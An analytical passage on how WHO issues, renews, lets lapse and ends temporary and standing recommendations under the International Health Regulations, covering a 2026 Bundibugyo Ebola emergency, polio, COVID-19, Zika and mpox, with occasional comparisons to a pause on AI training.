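WHO changed its advice as the epidemic grew. According to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026), the temporary recommendations issued on 24 August gave the DRC more detailed guidance and a new section on social measures, mass gatherings and movement inside the country. Channel Africa, a South African broadcaster, reported that they called for limits on crowding in food and entertainment venues and on motorcycle passengers. They also called for postponing mass gatherings wherever the virus was spreading in the community. In May, WHO had only asked governments to consider doing so.

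WHO's advice to other countries changed less. In its November recommendations, WHO asked them to identify and assess travellers who may have been exposed, without unnecessary interference with flights, Xinhua reported. Over six months WHO tightened its advice for the DRC considerably, but it still did not ask other countries to close their borders.

### What WHO wrote about closing borders

Before the formal text, WHO had attached several pages of interim "WHO advice" on the epidemic to the determination on 17 May, to be refined once the committee had met. WHO said that no country should close its borders or restrict travel or trade, because such measures usually come from fear and "have no basis in science". They push people towards unmonitored informal crossings, damage local economies and make it harder to supply the response. WHO also considered entry screening outside the region unnecessary.

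The 22 May wording is much milder. "At the time these temporary recommendations are issued", WHO did not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry to travellers from the affected states. WHO dropped the remark about science, the reasons, the reference to trade and the sentence on entry screening, and instead asked governments to report any measure affecting international traffic.

WHO did not explain the change, but the later wording is easier to defend. "No basis in science" was too strong, because the same document advised that contacts of patients not travel abroad for 21 days, and Article 18 allows WHO to recommend refusing entry. "At the time" also suits advice meant to change with the risk, because the committee can revise it without contradicting itself.

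The drawback is that a government looking for an excuse can read "at the time" as a hint that closures may soon be acceptable. WHO also dropped its best argument, that closures can push people to informal crossings without health checks. That argument applies however much risk a country accepts, because such a closure can leave the country less protected than before.

Other statements from WHO and its advisers were firmer than the formal text. On 20 May Blumberg, the committee's chair, told reporters that travel restrictions "are not recommended under the International Health Regulations", according to the news agency DPA. That accurately described the advice on this epidemic, but the IHR do not rule out such a recommendation. WHO's outbreak bulletin of 28 August again advised against "any restriction" of travel to or trade with affected countries, on the information then available. Governments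 could therefore choose between the cautious formal text and these firmer informal statements.

### Five days without formal recommendations

Five days passed between the determination and the formal recommendations. On 20 May, the day after the committee met, Anderson reported that it was still finalising its advice.

Tedros's decision to act before the committee met does not explain the delay. In 2024 the mpox committee met on 14 August, the day of the determination, but WHO did not issue the recommendations until 19 August, according to its *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024*. The later sets of Ebola recommendations came six days after the August meeting and eight days after the November one. WHO can work faster, as it did in July 2022, when the Director-General determined the first mpox emergency and issued recommendations on the same day.

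The interim advice was lawful, since Article 14 lets WHO advise governments at any time. But it was not a temporary recommendation. It had no expiry date, and Tedros issued it without the committee advice that Article 17 tells a Director-General to consider. The distinction also matters because the IHR define an "affected area" as a place for which WHO has recommended health measures, and "recommended" refers only to temporary or standing recommendations. Strictly speaking, Ituri was therefore not an affected area until 22 May.

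Officials did not always distinguish interim advice from formal recommendations. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office for the Americas, told its members on 17 May that the interim advice was "currently in effect" under the IHR. PAHO's *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) related to Bundibugyo virus disease* (2026) repeated the warning against border closures almost word for word. A health ministry reading it would have had little reason to suspect that the formal recommendations did not yet exist.

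The delay probably did little harm to public health, because the interim advice already covered emergency centres, contact tracing, isolation, exit screening, safe burials and clinical trials. The formal text added deadlines and reporting duties. On 26 May, WHO published practical guidance for countries far from the outbreak in a seven-page technical note, *Implementation of border health and international travel-related temporary recommendations* (2026).

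Governments made their border decisions within those five days. By 20 May Rwanda had closed its border with eastern DRC, and the United States had restricted entry for foreigners who had recently been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan. Both acted while WHO's strongest wording was its current advice, so the later, milder text cannot have encouraged them, and earlier formal recommendations would probably not have stopped them.

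A similar gap would matter more in a pause on AI training, because a company that knew the detailed terms were still days away could use the time to finish a training run.

### Reporting back to WHO

At the end of its 22 May recommendations, WHO asked every State Party, including those at low risk, to report each quarter on how far it had carried out the recommendations and what difficulties it had met. States would use a standard form that WHO would supply later. WHO wanted the reports to track progress and find gaps in national responses.

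It is unclear how many states have sent these reports. WHO's bulletin of 28 August, published just after the first three months ended, gives detailed counts of cases, contacts and investigated signals but not of reports. WHO tried something similar during the first mpox emergency by surveying governments on their response. PAHO's *Survey for WHO Member States / States Parties to the IHR* describes the purpose as engaging all states in carrying out the recommendations and building a sense of mutual accountability.

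Even if many governments reply, the replies are likely to overstate how well countries are following the recommendations, because a government that has ignored them has the least reason to fill in the form. If the quarters run from 22 May, the committee also met to review the recommendations shortly before each of the first two quarters ended, four days before 22 August and five days before 22 November. Unless states reported early, the committee advised on each new set without knowing what governments had done with the previous one.

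The evidence is better for the DRC, where responders publish their own figures. In May WHO asked for a daily health check on every contact under monitoring, and on 26 August health workers saw 22,091 of the 26,850 people on the list (82 per cent). That rate is high for a war zone, but it covers only the contacts whom health workers had identified. WHO reported that 452 of the 720 deaths in the three weeks to 17 November happened outside treatment centres, which suggests that many patients were never isolated.

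No comparable figures show whether a low-risk country has told its doctors how to recognise Bundibugyo. Outsiders cannot easily observe this preparation, so WHO depends on the reports most for these countries.

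## How temporary recommendations expire, are renewed or lapse

Temporary recommendations last three months, and the quarterly reports that WHO requested in May 2026 follow the same schedule. Article 15(3) of the IHR governs what happens after the three months, and WHO has applied it loosely. Going by the dates on WHO's documents, its recommendations have expired several times before a replacement was ready. In the polio and COVID-19 emergencies, they also continued for years after the last date that the IHR allow.

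### Rules for the advice and for the emergency

Under Article 15(3), in the text that WHO sent to governments with the 2024 amendments, temporary recommendations expire automatically three months after the Director-General issues them. The Director-General may end them early, modify them, or extend them for up to three months at a time, but they "may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after the determination" of the emergency they relate to.

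Temporary recommendations expire automatically unless the Director-General renews them, so the work falls on whoever wants the advice to continue. A government that dislikes a recommendation does not have to persuade anyone to withdraw it.

The determination has no expiry date. Under Article 12, an emergency ends only when the Director-General decides it has ended. The article gave no criterion for that decision until the 2024 amendments, which added that the event must no longer meet the definition of a PHEIC. The amendments set no deadline for checking whether it still does.

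An emergency and its temporary recommendations can end at different times. Mpox was still a PHEIC in the first week of June 2025, although the last set of recommendations had run out on 27 May. WHO's *Statement on the fifteenth meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2023) records that Tedros ended the COVID-19 emergency on 5 May 2023 and issued new temporary recommendations the same day. Article 15 allows recommendations after an emergency ends so that WHO can guard against a recurrence.

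In practice, the expiry of temporary recommendations brings the emergency itself back before the committee. The IHR do not require a Director-General to reconvene the committee at any interval. But the Director-General has to consider the committee's advice before modifying the recommendations, and when it meets for that purpose, the Director-General also asks it whether the event is still a PHEIC. In January 2022 WHO promised that the COVID-19 committee would meet again "within three months or earlier", according to the excerpts in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *IHR Emergency Committee* (2022). Expiry is an indirect safeguard, because if a Director-General let the recommendations lapse without replacing them, the emergency would stay in force with nothing to prompt a review.

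### Days without advice in force

The table lists the date each set of temporary recommendations expired and the date of the next advice. It includes two cases from 2023 in which standing recommendations replaced temporary ones after an emergency ended.

| Emergency | Set issued | Three months end | Next advice | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 5 May 2023 | 5 August 2023 | 9 August 2023 (standing) | 4 |
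| Mpox (first) | 11 May 2023 | 11 August 2023 | 21 August 2023 (standing) | 10 |
| Mpox (second) | 27 February 2025 | 27 May 2025 | 9 June 2025 | 13 |
| Polio | 9 April 2025 | 9 July 2025 | Published 28 July 2025 | Up to 19 |
| Bundibugyo Ebola | 22 May 2026 | 22 August 2026 | 24 August 2026 | 2 |
| Bundibugyo Ebola | 24 August 2026 | 24 November 2026 | 25 November 2026 | 1 |

The Ebola gaps are so short that they depend on how the three months are counted. If the period runs to the end of its last day, the November gap disappears and the August gap shrinks to Sunday 23 August. The August gap arose because the committee met on Tuesday 18 August, the old recommendations expired on Saturday, and Tedros did not issue the new ones until Monday.

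In November the committee met a week before the expiry date, but the new set was still late. On 18 November WHO (2026) promised updated recommendations "in the coming days". Xinhua reported that Tedros issued them on Wednesday 25 November, but WHO did not publish its notice until that Friday, which left a three-day gap between the two sets for anyone relying on the notice.

The mpox recommendations expired on 27 May 2025. The committee did not meet until 5 June, and Tedros issued the new set four days later, according to WHO's *Fourth meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2025). Slow drafting therefore cannot explain the 13-day gap. The expiry date was also the last day of that year's World Health Assembly, which may be why nobody had scheduled a meeting before it. Three months earlier, the committee had met on 25 February, and Tedros had issued the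 revised set within two days.

In its summary of the emergency, WHO dates the second set of mpox recommendations to 18 November 2024, a day before the first set expired. That date is probably wrong, because the committee held its second meeting on 22 November. Either way, there was a gap. If Tedros issued the second set on 18 November, it expired nine days before its replacement on 27 February 2025. If he issued it after the meeting, the first set had already lapsed. On any of the possible dates, there were at least eight days without recommendations in force between August 2024 and February 2025.

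A formal extension of a single sentence would have closed each of these gaps. Extensions can last as short a time as the Director-General likes, so Tedros could have prolonged the old set until the new one was ready. There is no sign that he did. Article 49 requires the Director-General to announce any extension, yet WHO's summary of the mpox emergency lists four sets of recommendations and no extension between them. WHO's published accounts of the August and November 2026 Ebola decisions also describe new recommendations without mentioning any extension of the old ones.

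The IHR treat temporary recommendations and the emergency separately, so WHO would have only a weak argument that Tedros implicitly extended the Ebola advice when he found, before it expired, that the emergency continued. The argument fails for mpox in May 2025, because there was no meeting or finding before the expiry date.

### A missing year of polio advice

The polio recommendations seem to have lapsed more often than any others. WHO's *Statement of 41rst meeting of polio IHR* (2025) gives 9 April 2025 as the date the extension took effect, one day before WHO published the statement. WHO published its statements on the next three meetings on 28 July 2025, 11 November 2025 and 4 March 2026. The last two dates come from *Polio*, a page by the British travel health service TravelHealthPro. If each three-month extension took effect at about the time of publication, as in April, the recommendations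 were out of force for about 19, 14 and 21 days.

WHO may have given some of those extensions earlier effective dates, but backdating alone could not have closed every gap. The Director-General declared the polio emergency on 5 May 2014, and the committee held its forty-fifth meeting 144 months later, on 14 May 2026, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The original recommendations and the 43 extensions that followed the second to forty-fourth meetings could cover at most 44 periods of three months, or 132 months. Unless Directors-General also extended the recommendations between meetings, they were out of force for at least a year in total.

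WHO kept to the schedule early on but later slipped. By February 2016 the committee had re-evaluated the situation every three months, according to *Key Messages regarding the IHR Temporary Recommendations* (2016), a briefing on the polio emergency. In 2026 WHO took seven weeks to publish the statement on the January meeting, more than half the time the advice in it was due to last. The latest extension on the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's status page took effect in May 2026 and, unless the page is out of date, ran out in August.

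### What a gap changed

In practice the gaps changed very little. No government is known to have relaxed a measure because WHO's advice had lapsed for a weekend, or even for two weeks. Governments carry out the advice through their own laws and budgets, which do not expire when WHO's text does. The emergency determination also stayed in force, and with it WHO's duties on access to medicines and vaccines. In the second mpox emergency, countries also had WHO's standing recommendations on mpox, which it had extended until August 2025.

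*Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)* (Nannini and Burci, 2024) describes WHO's recommendations as a benchmark for judging national measures, including the stricter ones that governments adopt on their own. During a gap between temporary recommendations, there is no current benchmark. For example, WHO advises some countries with polio to stop residents from travelling abroad without proof of vaccination. A country that does this is following WHO's advice while the recommendations are in force. Once they lapse, the same rule becomes the country's own restriction on travel, which it may have to justify under Article 43, though nobody seems to have insisted on this.

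WHO can be careless about dates because its temporary recommendations are not binding. If a binding halt to AI training expired before it was renewed, a company could lawfully restart a training run the next day.

### An outer limit that depends on the month

The IHR set the outer limit by counting Assemblies rather than months. Since the Assembly normally meets in May, the limit is twelve months plus the wait between the determination and the next Assembly. Temporary recommendations can last little more than a year for an emergency declared in early May, but almost two years for one declared in June. The table shows this limit for all nine emergencies, rounded to the nearest month.

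| Emergency | Determined | Second Assembly afterwards | Months allowed | End of the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | April 2009 | May 2010 | 13 | Nearly 3 months after the limit |
| Polio | May 2014 | May 2015 | 13 | Continuing, over 11 years after the limit |
| Ebola, West Africa | August 2014 | May 2016 | 22 | 2 months before |
| Zika | February 2016 | May 2017 | 16 | 6 months before |
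| Ebola, DRC | July 2019 | May 2021 | 22 | 11 months before |
| COVID-19 | January 2020 | May 2021 | 16 | 23 months after |
| Mpox (first) | July 2022 | May 2024 | 22 | A year before |
| Mpox (second) | August 2024 | May 2026 | 21 | 8 months before |
| Bundibugyo Ebola | May 2026 | May 2027 | 12 | Continuing |

The limit applies only to the recommendations, so an emergency can lawfully outlast it. In principle, the H1N1 emergency could have continued through the summer of 2010 with no temporary recommendations in force.

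Tedros determined the Bundibugyo emergency on 17 May 2026, just before that month's Assembly opened. That Assembly counts as the first after the declaration, so the temporary recommendations must end with the May 2027 Assembly. If he had waited until the 2026 Assembly was over, they could have run until May 2028. Declaring early was otherwise to his credit, but it halved the time available for temporary recommendations.

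The drafters probably did not want this result, since they could have written a number of months if they cared about the exact length. The limit makes more sense as a way of returning a long emergency to governments. Standing recommendations, unlike temporary ones, go to the Assembly for consideration, and Nannini and Burci think the drafters probably wanted political oversight of long-lasting measures that affect travel and trade. A limit of two Assemblies would give governments two yearly meetings to anticipate a problem before WHO had to use the procedure that involves them.

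The Ebola epidemic will soon reach this point. The recommendations Tedros issued on 25 November expire on 25 February 2027. If he renews them then for a full three months, they will last until about the time of the 2027 Assembly, and on a strict reading that renewal would be the last. With transmission in the DRC still high, WHO may well want to keep advising after May.

### How polio and COVID-19 passed the limit

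In early May 2015 the Director-General, then Margaret Chan, accepted the polio committee's advice to extend the temporary recommendations, as Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *POLIO [to 9 May 2015]* (2015) reported. That year's Assembly, held from 18 to 26 May, was the second since the determination, so the recommendations should have ended when it closed. In August the committee met for the sixth time and unanimously recommended extending them for another three months, according to Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *POLIO [to 22 August 2015]* (2015). Including that extension, WHO has extended the polio recommendations 40 times since the Assembly closed.

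The COVID-19 recommendations reached their time limit at the World Health Assembly of May 2021, but Tedros renewed them after each of the next seven committee meetings, from July 2021 to January 2023. He issued a final set on the day he ended the emergency.

WHO does not appear to have published a legal explanation for either case. The *Key Messages* briefing on polio dates from nine months after the limit had passed, but when it explains how long the advice would last, it mentions only three months and the possibility of extension. Nannini and Burci also leave out the limit when they compare how long temporary and standing recommendations last, which is striking because Nannini works in WHO's legal office and Burci was WHO's chief lawyer in 2015. At least four arguments could support what WHO did.

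WHO could treat every review as a new determination. After each meeting Tedros "determined" that COVID-19 continued to be a PHEIC, and if that restarts the count, the limit moves later every quarter. The limit would still cap advice that WHO keeps in place after an emergency has ended, when there are no more determinations. But Article 15(3) refers to "the determination" of an emergency, in the singular, and WHO dates the polio emergency from May 2014.

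WHO could also argue that each set is new, so that nothing "continues". This fits the mpox and Ebola emergencies, where the Director-General issues a complete revised text each time. It does not fit polio, where WHO expressly extends the existing recommendations, or COVID-19. In January 2022 WHO labelled nine of its eleven COVID-19 recommendations as modified, one as new and one as extended. The extended one advised countries not to make proof of vaccination the only way to qualify for international travel. By WHO's own label, it had continued more than seven months past the limit.

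A better textual argument comes from the first paragraph of Article 15, which requires the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations if a PHEIC is occurring. If that duty lasts as long as the emergency, a Director-General in the third year of a pandemic cannot obey both that paragraph and the time limit, and might reasonably choose to keep advising. But in such conflicts the specific rule usually qualifies the general one, and here the time limit is the specific rule.

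The remaining argument rests on what governments have accepted. In international law, the way parties apply a treaty over time can affect its interpretation. Governments have held eleven yearly Assemblies since the polio advice passed its limit, and they have let the practice continue. They also left the limit in place when they adopted the 2024 amendments, which changed the sentence containing it only by adding the words "including a pandemic emergency". A Review Committee's summary, published by WHO, lists six proposed amendments to Article 15, none of which concerns the limit.

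This last argument is the strongest, but not conclusive. Governments may have approved of the practice or may not have noticed the conflict. It would also be odd for them to re-adopt a limit in 2024 while intending it to have no effect. WHO's practice conflicts with the plain meaning of the text, and its best defence is the lack of complaints.

The complaints on record concern the length of the polio emergency, not the lawfulness of the advice. In WHO's *Statement of the Thirtieth Polio IHR Emergency Committee*, the members acknowledged "concerns regarding the lengthy duration" but recommended three more months. They did the same in December 2023 and suggested asking a Review Committee about standing recommendations. In March 2024 they again advised an extension and stressed the need to explore alternatives, according to *Public health round-up*, a news column in WHO's *Bulletin*. WHO did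 not say who had raised the concerns.

No government has made a legal objection, which is unsurprising because a state that disagrees with non-binding advice can ignore it far more easily than it can dispute Article 15 with WHO. Exceeding the limit disadvantages the Assembly as a whole, which has never had to consider the polio recommendations as it would standing ones. *Key Messages* stated that the advice did not need the Assembly's endorsement, which was correct in 2014 but was the point in dispute after May 2015.

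### Ninety reviews

Committees have reviewed existing emergencies 90 times, counting every numbered meeting after the one that accompanied the determination of an emergency. The H1N1 figure includes three early meetings that were mostly about WHO's separate pandemic scale.

| Emergency | Reviews | Emergency continued | Emergency ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Polio | 44 | 44 | 0 |
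| Ebola, West Africa | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Zika | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Ebola, DRC | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| COVID-19 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| Mpox (first) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mpox (second) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Bundibugyo Ebola | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **90** | **83** | **7** |

The emergency continued after 92 per cent of reviews, or 85 per cent excluding polio. No Director-General is known to have rejected a committee's advice at a review.

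The high renewal rate does not by itself show that the reviews were a formality. If an emergency lasts a year and the committee reviews it every three months, there will be three renewals and one ending even if the committee judges correctly each time. The test is whether members applied the definition of a PHEIC and whether the evidence could have led them to a different answer.

In most emergencies, a review could change the outcome. The Zika committee advised ending that emergency at its fourth review, and the committees on Ebola in the DRC and on the second mpox emergency also advised ending theirs. The reviews also changed the advice, as the labels on the COVID-19 recommendations and the stricter Ebola advice of August 2026 show. Members renewing out of habit would have had little reason to rewrite nine items out of eleven.

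By February 2023, during the first mpox emergency, cases had been falling for half a year. According to WHO's *Fourth meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) (IHR) Emergency Committee* (2023), the members considered how "to sustain attention and resources" and advised keeping the emergency in place while countries prepared to absorb mpox into their ordinary programmes. That aim is understandable, but it is not part of the definition of a PHEIC. At about the same time, the Review Committee on the amendments wrote that whether a PHEIC continues should depend on the criteria in Article 1, and that a need to raise money did not seem to be one of them. The mpox committee advised ending the emergency at its next meeting, three months later.

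### Why the polio reviews always reach the same answer

The polio committee has renewed the emergency both when cases were falling and when they were rising. In August 2015 it argued that eradication had reached a critical final stage and that a loss of momentum could undo the gains. Two countries reported a total of 74 wild polio cases that year, the fewest recorded up to then. Cases rose to 99 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025. Cases caused by vaccine-derived strains, which can arise when the weakened virus in oral vaccine spreads among unvaccinated people, fell from 463 in 2024 to 202 in 2025. In January 2026 the committee again voted unanimously to continue the emergency, according to WHO's *Statement of the forty-fourth meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

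The members had evidence of a risk that polio would cross borders. Laboratories had found wild poliovirus in sewage in Hamburg in October 2025, and its genetic sequence linked it to a virus found in Kandahar that August. Violence and poor access had kept health workers from an estimated 250,000 children in one part of north-west Pakistan. In northern Yemen, more than 4.5 million young children lived in areas that had had no proper vaccination response.

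A test that requires only a risk of spread will be met as long as the virus exists anywhere. The low threshold that lets a Director-General declare an emergency on thin evidence also makes the emergency hard to end. The polio emergency could end under the definition's requirement that an event be "extraordinary", since after twelve years it is hard to call the spread of polio unusual or unexpected. In its January 2026 conclusions, the committee listed many reasons to think the virus could spread internationally but did not explain why the situation was still extraordinary.

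The committee treats individual countries much more strictly. A country stops counting as infected about 13 months after its last detection, provided later tests are negative. It then spends 12 months on a watch list before the temporary recommendations stop applying to it. Germany, whose last positive sample dates from 13 October 2025, could stop counting as infected in November 2026 and leave the watch list a year later. The reviews also move countries between groups. After the January 2026 meeting, TravelHealthPro listed six countries whose status had changed, including Finland, Ghana and Spain.

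Even so, some of this looks mechanical. Because of the Hamburg samples, WHO put Germany on the same list as Afghanistan and Pakistan. It advises all eleven countries on that list to declare polio a national emergency at the level of head of state or government, and to stop residents from leaving without proof of vaccination. A committee that weighed the least restrictive measure for each country would be very unlikely to choose these for Germany, where no one had fallen ill.

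The committee has not published an equivalent of the 13-month rule for the emergency as a whole. It could have named a condition, such as a year without wild virus outside Afghanistan and Pakistan, and checked it each quarter. Without one, the committee starts each meeting by asking whether some risk remains, and for polio the answer will be yes until the virus is gone.

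## Ending an emergency and moving to longer-term advice

Seven emergencies have ended, but the polio emergency has not. Under Article 12(5) of the IHR, an emergency ends when the Director-General concludes that the event no longer meets the definition of a PHEIC. An event must meet every part of that definition, so the emergency ends once the Director-General concludes that any one part no longer applies. A disease can therefore still be killing people in many countries when its emergency ends.

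### Who can propose an ending

Under Article 49, a state where the event has occurred may propose that the Director-General end the emergency or withdraw the temporary recommendations, and it may present its case to the Emergency Committee. Other states have no such right, though in a pandemic nearly every government would qualify.

The Director-General then consults the affected states and considers the committee's advice, the scientific evidence and the risks. The list of factors for ending an emergency leaves out the four-question test in Annex 2, which is a factor in declaring one. This makes sense, because officials use that test to spot new events. The affected states cannot veto either decision.

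Since 2024 the article has referred to the "relevant" definition, because a pandemic emergency has its own definition. This seems to let a Director-General end a pandemic emergency while keeping the ordinary PHEIC in force, though the occasion to do so has not yet arisen.

### How the COVID-19 emergency ended

In late January 2023 the committee thought the pandemic was probably at a transition point but advised keeping the emergency in place. According to WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), countries had reported an average of more than 16,000 deaths a week since late September. By the next meeting, on 4 May, the average had fallen to about 8,000, and 82 per cent of people over 60 had completed their first course of vaccine.

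The committee had also asked WHO what would change if the emergency ended, especially for vaccines and tests that countries were using under WHO's emergency authorisation. In the report of the May meeting, WHO (2023) answered that Tedros would keep authorising them and that COVAX, the scheme that supplied vaccines to poorer countries, would continue to provide funded doses through 2023.

The members then went through the three parts of the definition. WHO still rated the global risk as high, and the virus was still spreading and evolving everywhere, but the committee concluded that it was "no longer an unusual or unexpected event". Tedros ended the emergency the next day.

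That reasoning fits the definition but does not explain the timing, because COVID-19 was hardly unexpected in January 2023 or even a year earlier. The members also discussed the benefits and drawbacks of keeping the emergency in place, which are not part of the definition. Falling deaths and the assurances about vaccines probably influenced the timing more than any change in how unusual the disease was.

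Countries were also reporting much less data to WHO, as Tedros told the members. By August only 25 per cent of countries were still reporting deaths and 11 per cent hospital admissions, according to Medical Brief's *WHO issues new advisory for global Covid response plans*. Some of the fall in reported deaths was therefore due to reduced reporting. Reduced reporting is unlikely to explain most of the fall, because weekly reported deaths dropped by about 95 per cent between early 2022 and mid-2023, and by then nearly everyone had some immunity from vaccination or infection.

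### Four days between two sets of advice

Tedros issued seven new temporary recommendations when he ended the emergency. Article 15 allows this for "preventing or promptly detecting" a recurrence. Advice to keep monitoring variants clearly serves that purpose. The connection is less clear for advice to support research on long COVID or restore other health programmes, and WHO did not explain it.

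These recommendations were meant to fill the gap until standing recommendations could be issued. Under Article 53, the Director-General must ask a Review Committee for its views before issuing standing recommendations. Any state may propose standing recommendations through the Director-General or send the committee information. The Director-General then decides, sends governments the decision and the committee's views, and submits the decision to the next World Health Assembly.

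Nobody had used this procedure before 2023. Tedros announced on 5 May that he would use it, but the Review Committee did not meet until 27 July, 83 days later and eight days before the temporary recommendations expired on 4 August. WHO staff had already drafted the new advice. The committee's 20 members discussed it in two closed sessions, met governments and other organisations once, and delivered their report on the day the temporary recommendations expired.

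Tedros issued the standing recommendations on 9 August, so neither they nor the temporary recommendations were in force from 5 to 8 August. The committee had suggested starting the standing recommendations on 5 August, which would have left no gap. Drafting and review took little more than a week, so an earlier first meeting would have prevented the gap. The mpox committee began on the same day but finished on 16 August, which left a longer gap.

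The members disagreed about whether standing recommendations were needed. Some worried they would distract governments from more pressing diseases, or thought ordinary technical advice would work better. A majority found them necessary, and the committee eventually gave them a weak endorsement, agreeing that they "may prove useful".

They also disagreed about scope. On a narrow reading of the IHR, WHO should recommend only measures that directly reduce international spread or protect traffic. On a broad reading, it can also recommend measures to control a disease inside a country, because they indirectly reduce international spread. The committee could not agree on two proposals, one on clinical care and one on fair access to vaccines and treatments, and left them to Tedros. He kept at least the one on access, which Nannini and Burci quote from the final text.

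Nannini and Burci point out that WHO could issue standing recommendations for a risk that never became a PHEIC. WHO has not yet done this, but it would partly make up for the lack of an intermediate alert, and the COVID-19 committee's timetable suggests that issuing them need not take long.

### End dates that the IHR do not require

The IHR set no duration for standing recommendations. The COVID-19 Review Committee still advised a fixed period, for example until 30 April 2025, when WHO's two-year COVID-19 plan was due to end. Tedros adopted that date and set a one-year period for the mpox recommendations.

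| Standing recommendations | In force from | First end date | Later end dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 9 August 2023 | 30 April 2025 | 30 April 2026 |
| Mpox | 21 August 2023 | 20 August 2024 | 20 August 2025, then 20 August 2026 |

The last date in each row is the latest that WHO is known to have set. Unless Tedros has extended them again, the COVID-19 advice lapsed after nearly two years and nine months and the mpox advice lapsed after three years.

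The mpox extensions came at the last minute. The recommendations were due to expire on 20 August 2024, and WHO (2024) told governments of the first extension only after the emergency declaration of 14 August. The letter for the second is dated the day the first extension expired.

Extensions also receive less scrutiny than the original advice. Article 16 lets WHO modify or terminate standing recommendations but does not mention extending them, and the 2024 amendments mention extensions only in a paragraph on access to health products. When WHO extended the COVID-19 advice, it cited the Review Committee's views, but the only such committee known to have met did so in 2023.

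The Assembly's role has also shrunk. Tedros submitted the original COVID-19 recommendations to the Assembly "for its consideration" (WHO, *Standing recommendations for COVID-19*). He planned to present the latest mpox extension to the 2026 Assembly only "for information" (WHO, *Extension of the standing recommendations for mpox*, 2025).

The end dates of standing recommendations still have some value, because someone at WHO has to decide every year or two whether to extend the advice. But a committee reviews temporary recommendations about every three months, while the standing recommendations on COVID-19 seem to have relied until 2026 on one Review Committee's advice from 2023.

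### Zika

The Zika emergency ended in 2016, before WHO had ever used standing recommendations. Margaret Chan had declared the emergency on 1 February that year over clusters of neurological disorders and microcephaly (an unusually small head in a baby) in areas where the mosquito-borne Zika virus was spreading. Researchers had not yet shown that the virus was the cause.

Chan ended the Zika emergency on 18 November. The virus was still circulating, but the committee had advised that Zika had become a lasting problem that needed a long-term programme.

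Anthony Fauci, who headed the US government's infectious disease institute, asked why WHO could not wait a couple of months, since summer was just beginning in the southern hemisphere and mosquitoes might bring the virus back. Lawrence Gostin, a specialist in global health law at Georgetown University, feared that governments and donors would use the announcement as a reason to pull back. WHO replied that it was not downgrading Zika, and that a long-term programme showed that its response would last.

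Cases in the Americas fell steeply in 2017, so Fauci's worry did not come true. Gostin's is harder to dismiss, because funding for research and affected families could have ended even as cases fell.

The Zika emergency concerned an unexplained event, so an explanation could end it even though the explanation was bad news. A training pause could end similarly if its purpose were to find out whether a model has a particular dangerous ability. If the model has it, longer-term rules would have to follow the pause, since otherwise developers could resume training just when the danger was confirmed.

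### Did the first mpox emergency end too soon?

Tedros ended the first mpox emergency on 11 May 2023 and declared a second one 15 months later. In between, WHO was optimistic. In August 2023, the Review Committee advising on mpox worked with a draft WHO strategy for "achieving elimination of human-to-human transmission" (WHO, 2023). The final version, from May 2024, has "prevention and control" in its title instead.

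One argument against ending the first mpox emergency when WHO did is that more than half of the cases and nearly three quarters of the deaths reported by July 2026 came later. Countries had reported about 87,000 cases and 140 deaths when the emergency ended. WHO's *Global initiative launched to improve access to mpox vaccines* (2026) reports 190,683 confirmed cases and 529 deaths from January 2022 to July 2026.

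Critics can also argue that WHO ended the mpox emergency when the disease stopped being a problem for rich countries. Mpox had circulated in the DRC for decades, and the country reported over 14,000 suspected cases in 2023, more than in any earlier year, while the rest of the world was winding down its response. Sania Nishtar, who heads Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries, said in 2026 that lower-income countries "were left behind" on access to vaccines in the 2022 outbreak.

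Defenders of ending the first emergency reply that the second involved a different virus strain. Clade IIb caused the 2022 outbreak, while the 2024 declaration followed the spread of clade Ib, which researchers had not yet identified when the first emergency ended in May 2023. Clade IIb has not returned at anything near its earlier scale. In the United States, reported infections in September and October 2025 were double those of a year earlier but had fallen back to background levels by December, according to *Monkeypox Virus Surveillance*. One would expect this low, persistent spread from a disease that is no longer extraordinary.

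WHO can also declare an emergency again after ending it, as it did for mpox in August 2024. Prolonging the first emergency might not have helped the DRC much, because vaccination campaigns had not started there during its nine and a half months. The first doses for the outbreak arrived in September 2024, a few weeks after the second declaration.

The replies are convincing on the definition. The outbreak that Tedros had declared an emergency was fading, and the committee could not have cited a strain nobody knew about as a reason to extend the declaration. The criticism about the DRC still has force, but it concerns what WHO and donors did during and after the emergency. Standing recommendations were in force for the whole year before the second declaration. In them, WHO reasonably advised countries to keep up surveillance and testing for mpox, but the recommendations could not supply vaccines.

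### The second mpox ending

WHO ended the second emergency on 5 September 2025 because of sustained declines in cases and deaths in the DRC, according to Michigan Public's *This virus seems like it's no longer a problem* (2025). The South African broadcaster eNCA reported that Dimie Ogoina, the committee's chair, said the share of patients who died in endemic regions had fallen from 3.6 per cent to about 1 per cent.

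The day before, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, had said the decline was "not yet stable enough" to lift its own continental emergency, which it lifted in January 2026. The DRC lifted its national emergency on 2 April, according to Disease Daily's *Insights into Global.health mpox clade Ib Outbreak Surveillance*. The three bodies applied different tests to different areas, so the later dates do not show that WHO was wrong. A country still treating thousands of patients has reason to keep emergency powers after the danger to other countries has fallen.

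A harder test came in December 2025, when a clade Ib mpox outbreak began in Madagascar. By 14 June 2026 it had caused 2,117 confirmed cases and seven deaths. It was the largest mpox outbreak in the world at the time and was not under control, according to WHO's *Mpox Multi-country external situation report no. 67* (2026). The true number of cases was probably higher, since 65 per cent of tests in the latest week were positive. WHO did not declare a third emergency. The event was hard to call extraordinary, because there was about one death for every 300 confirmed cases and the virus was by then familiar.

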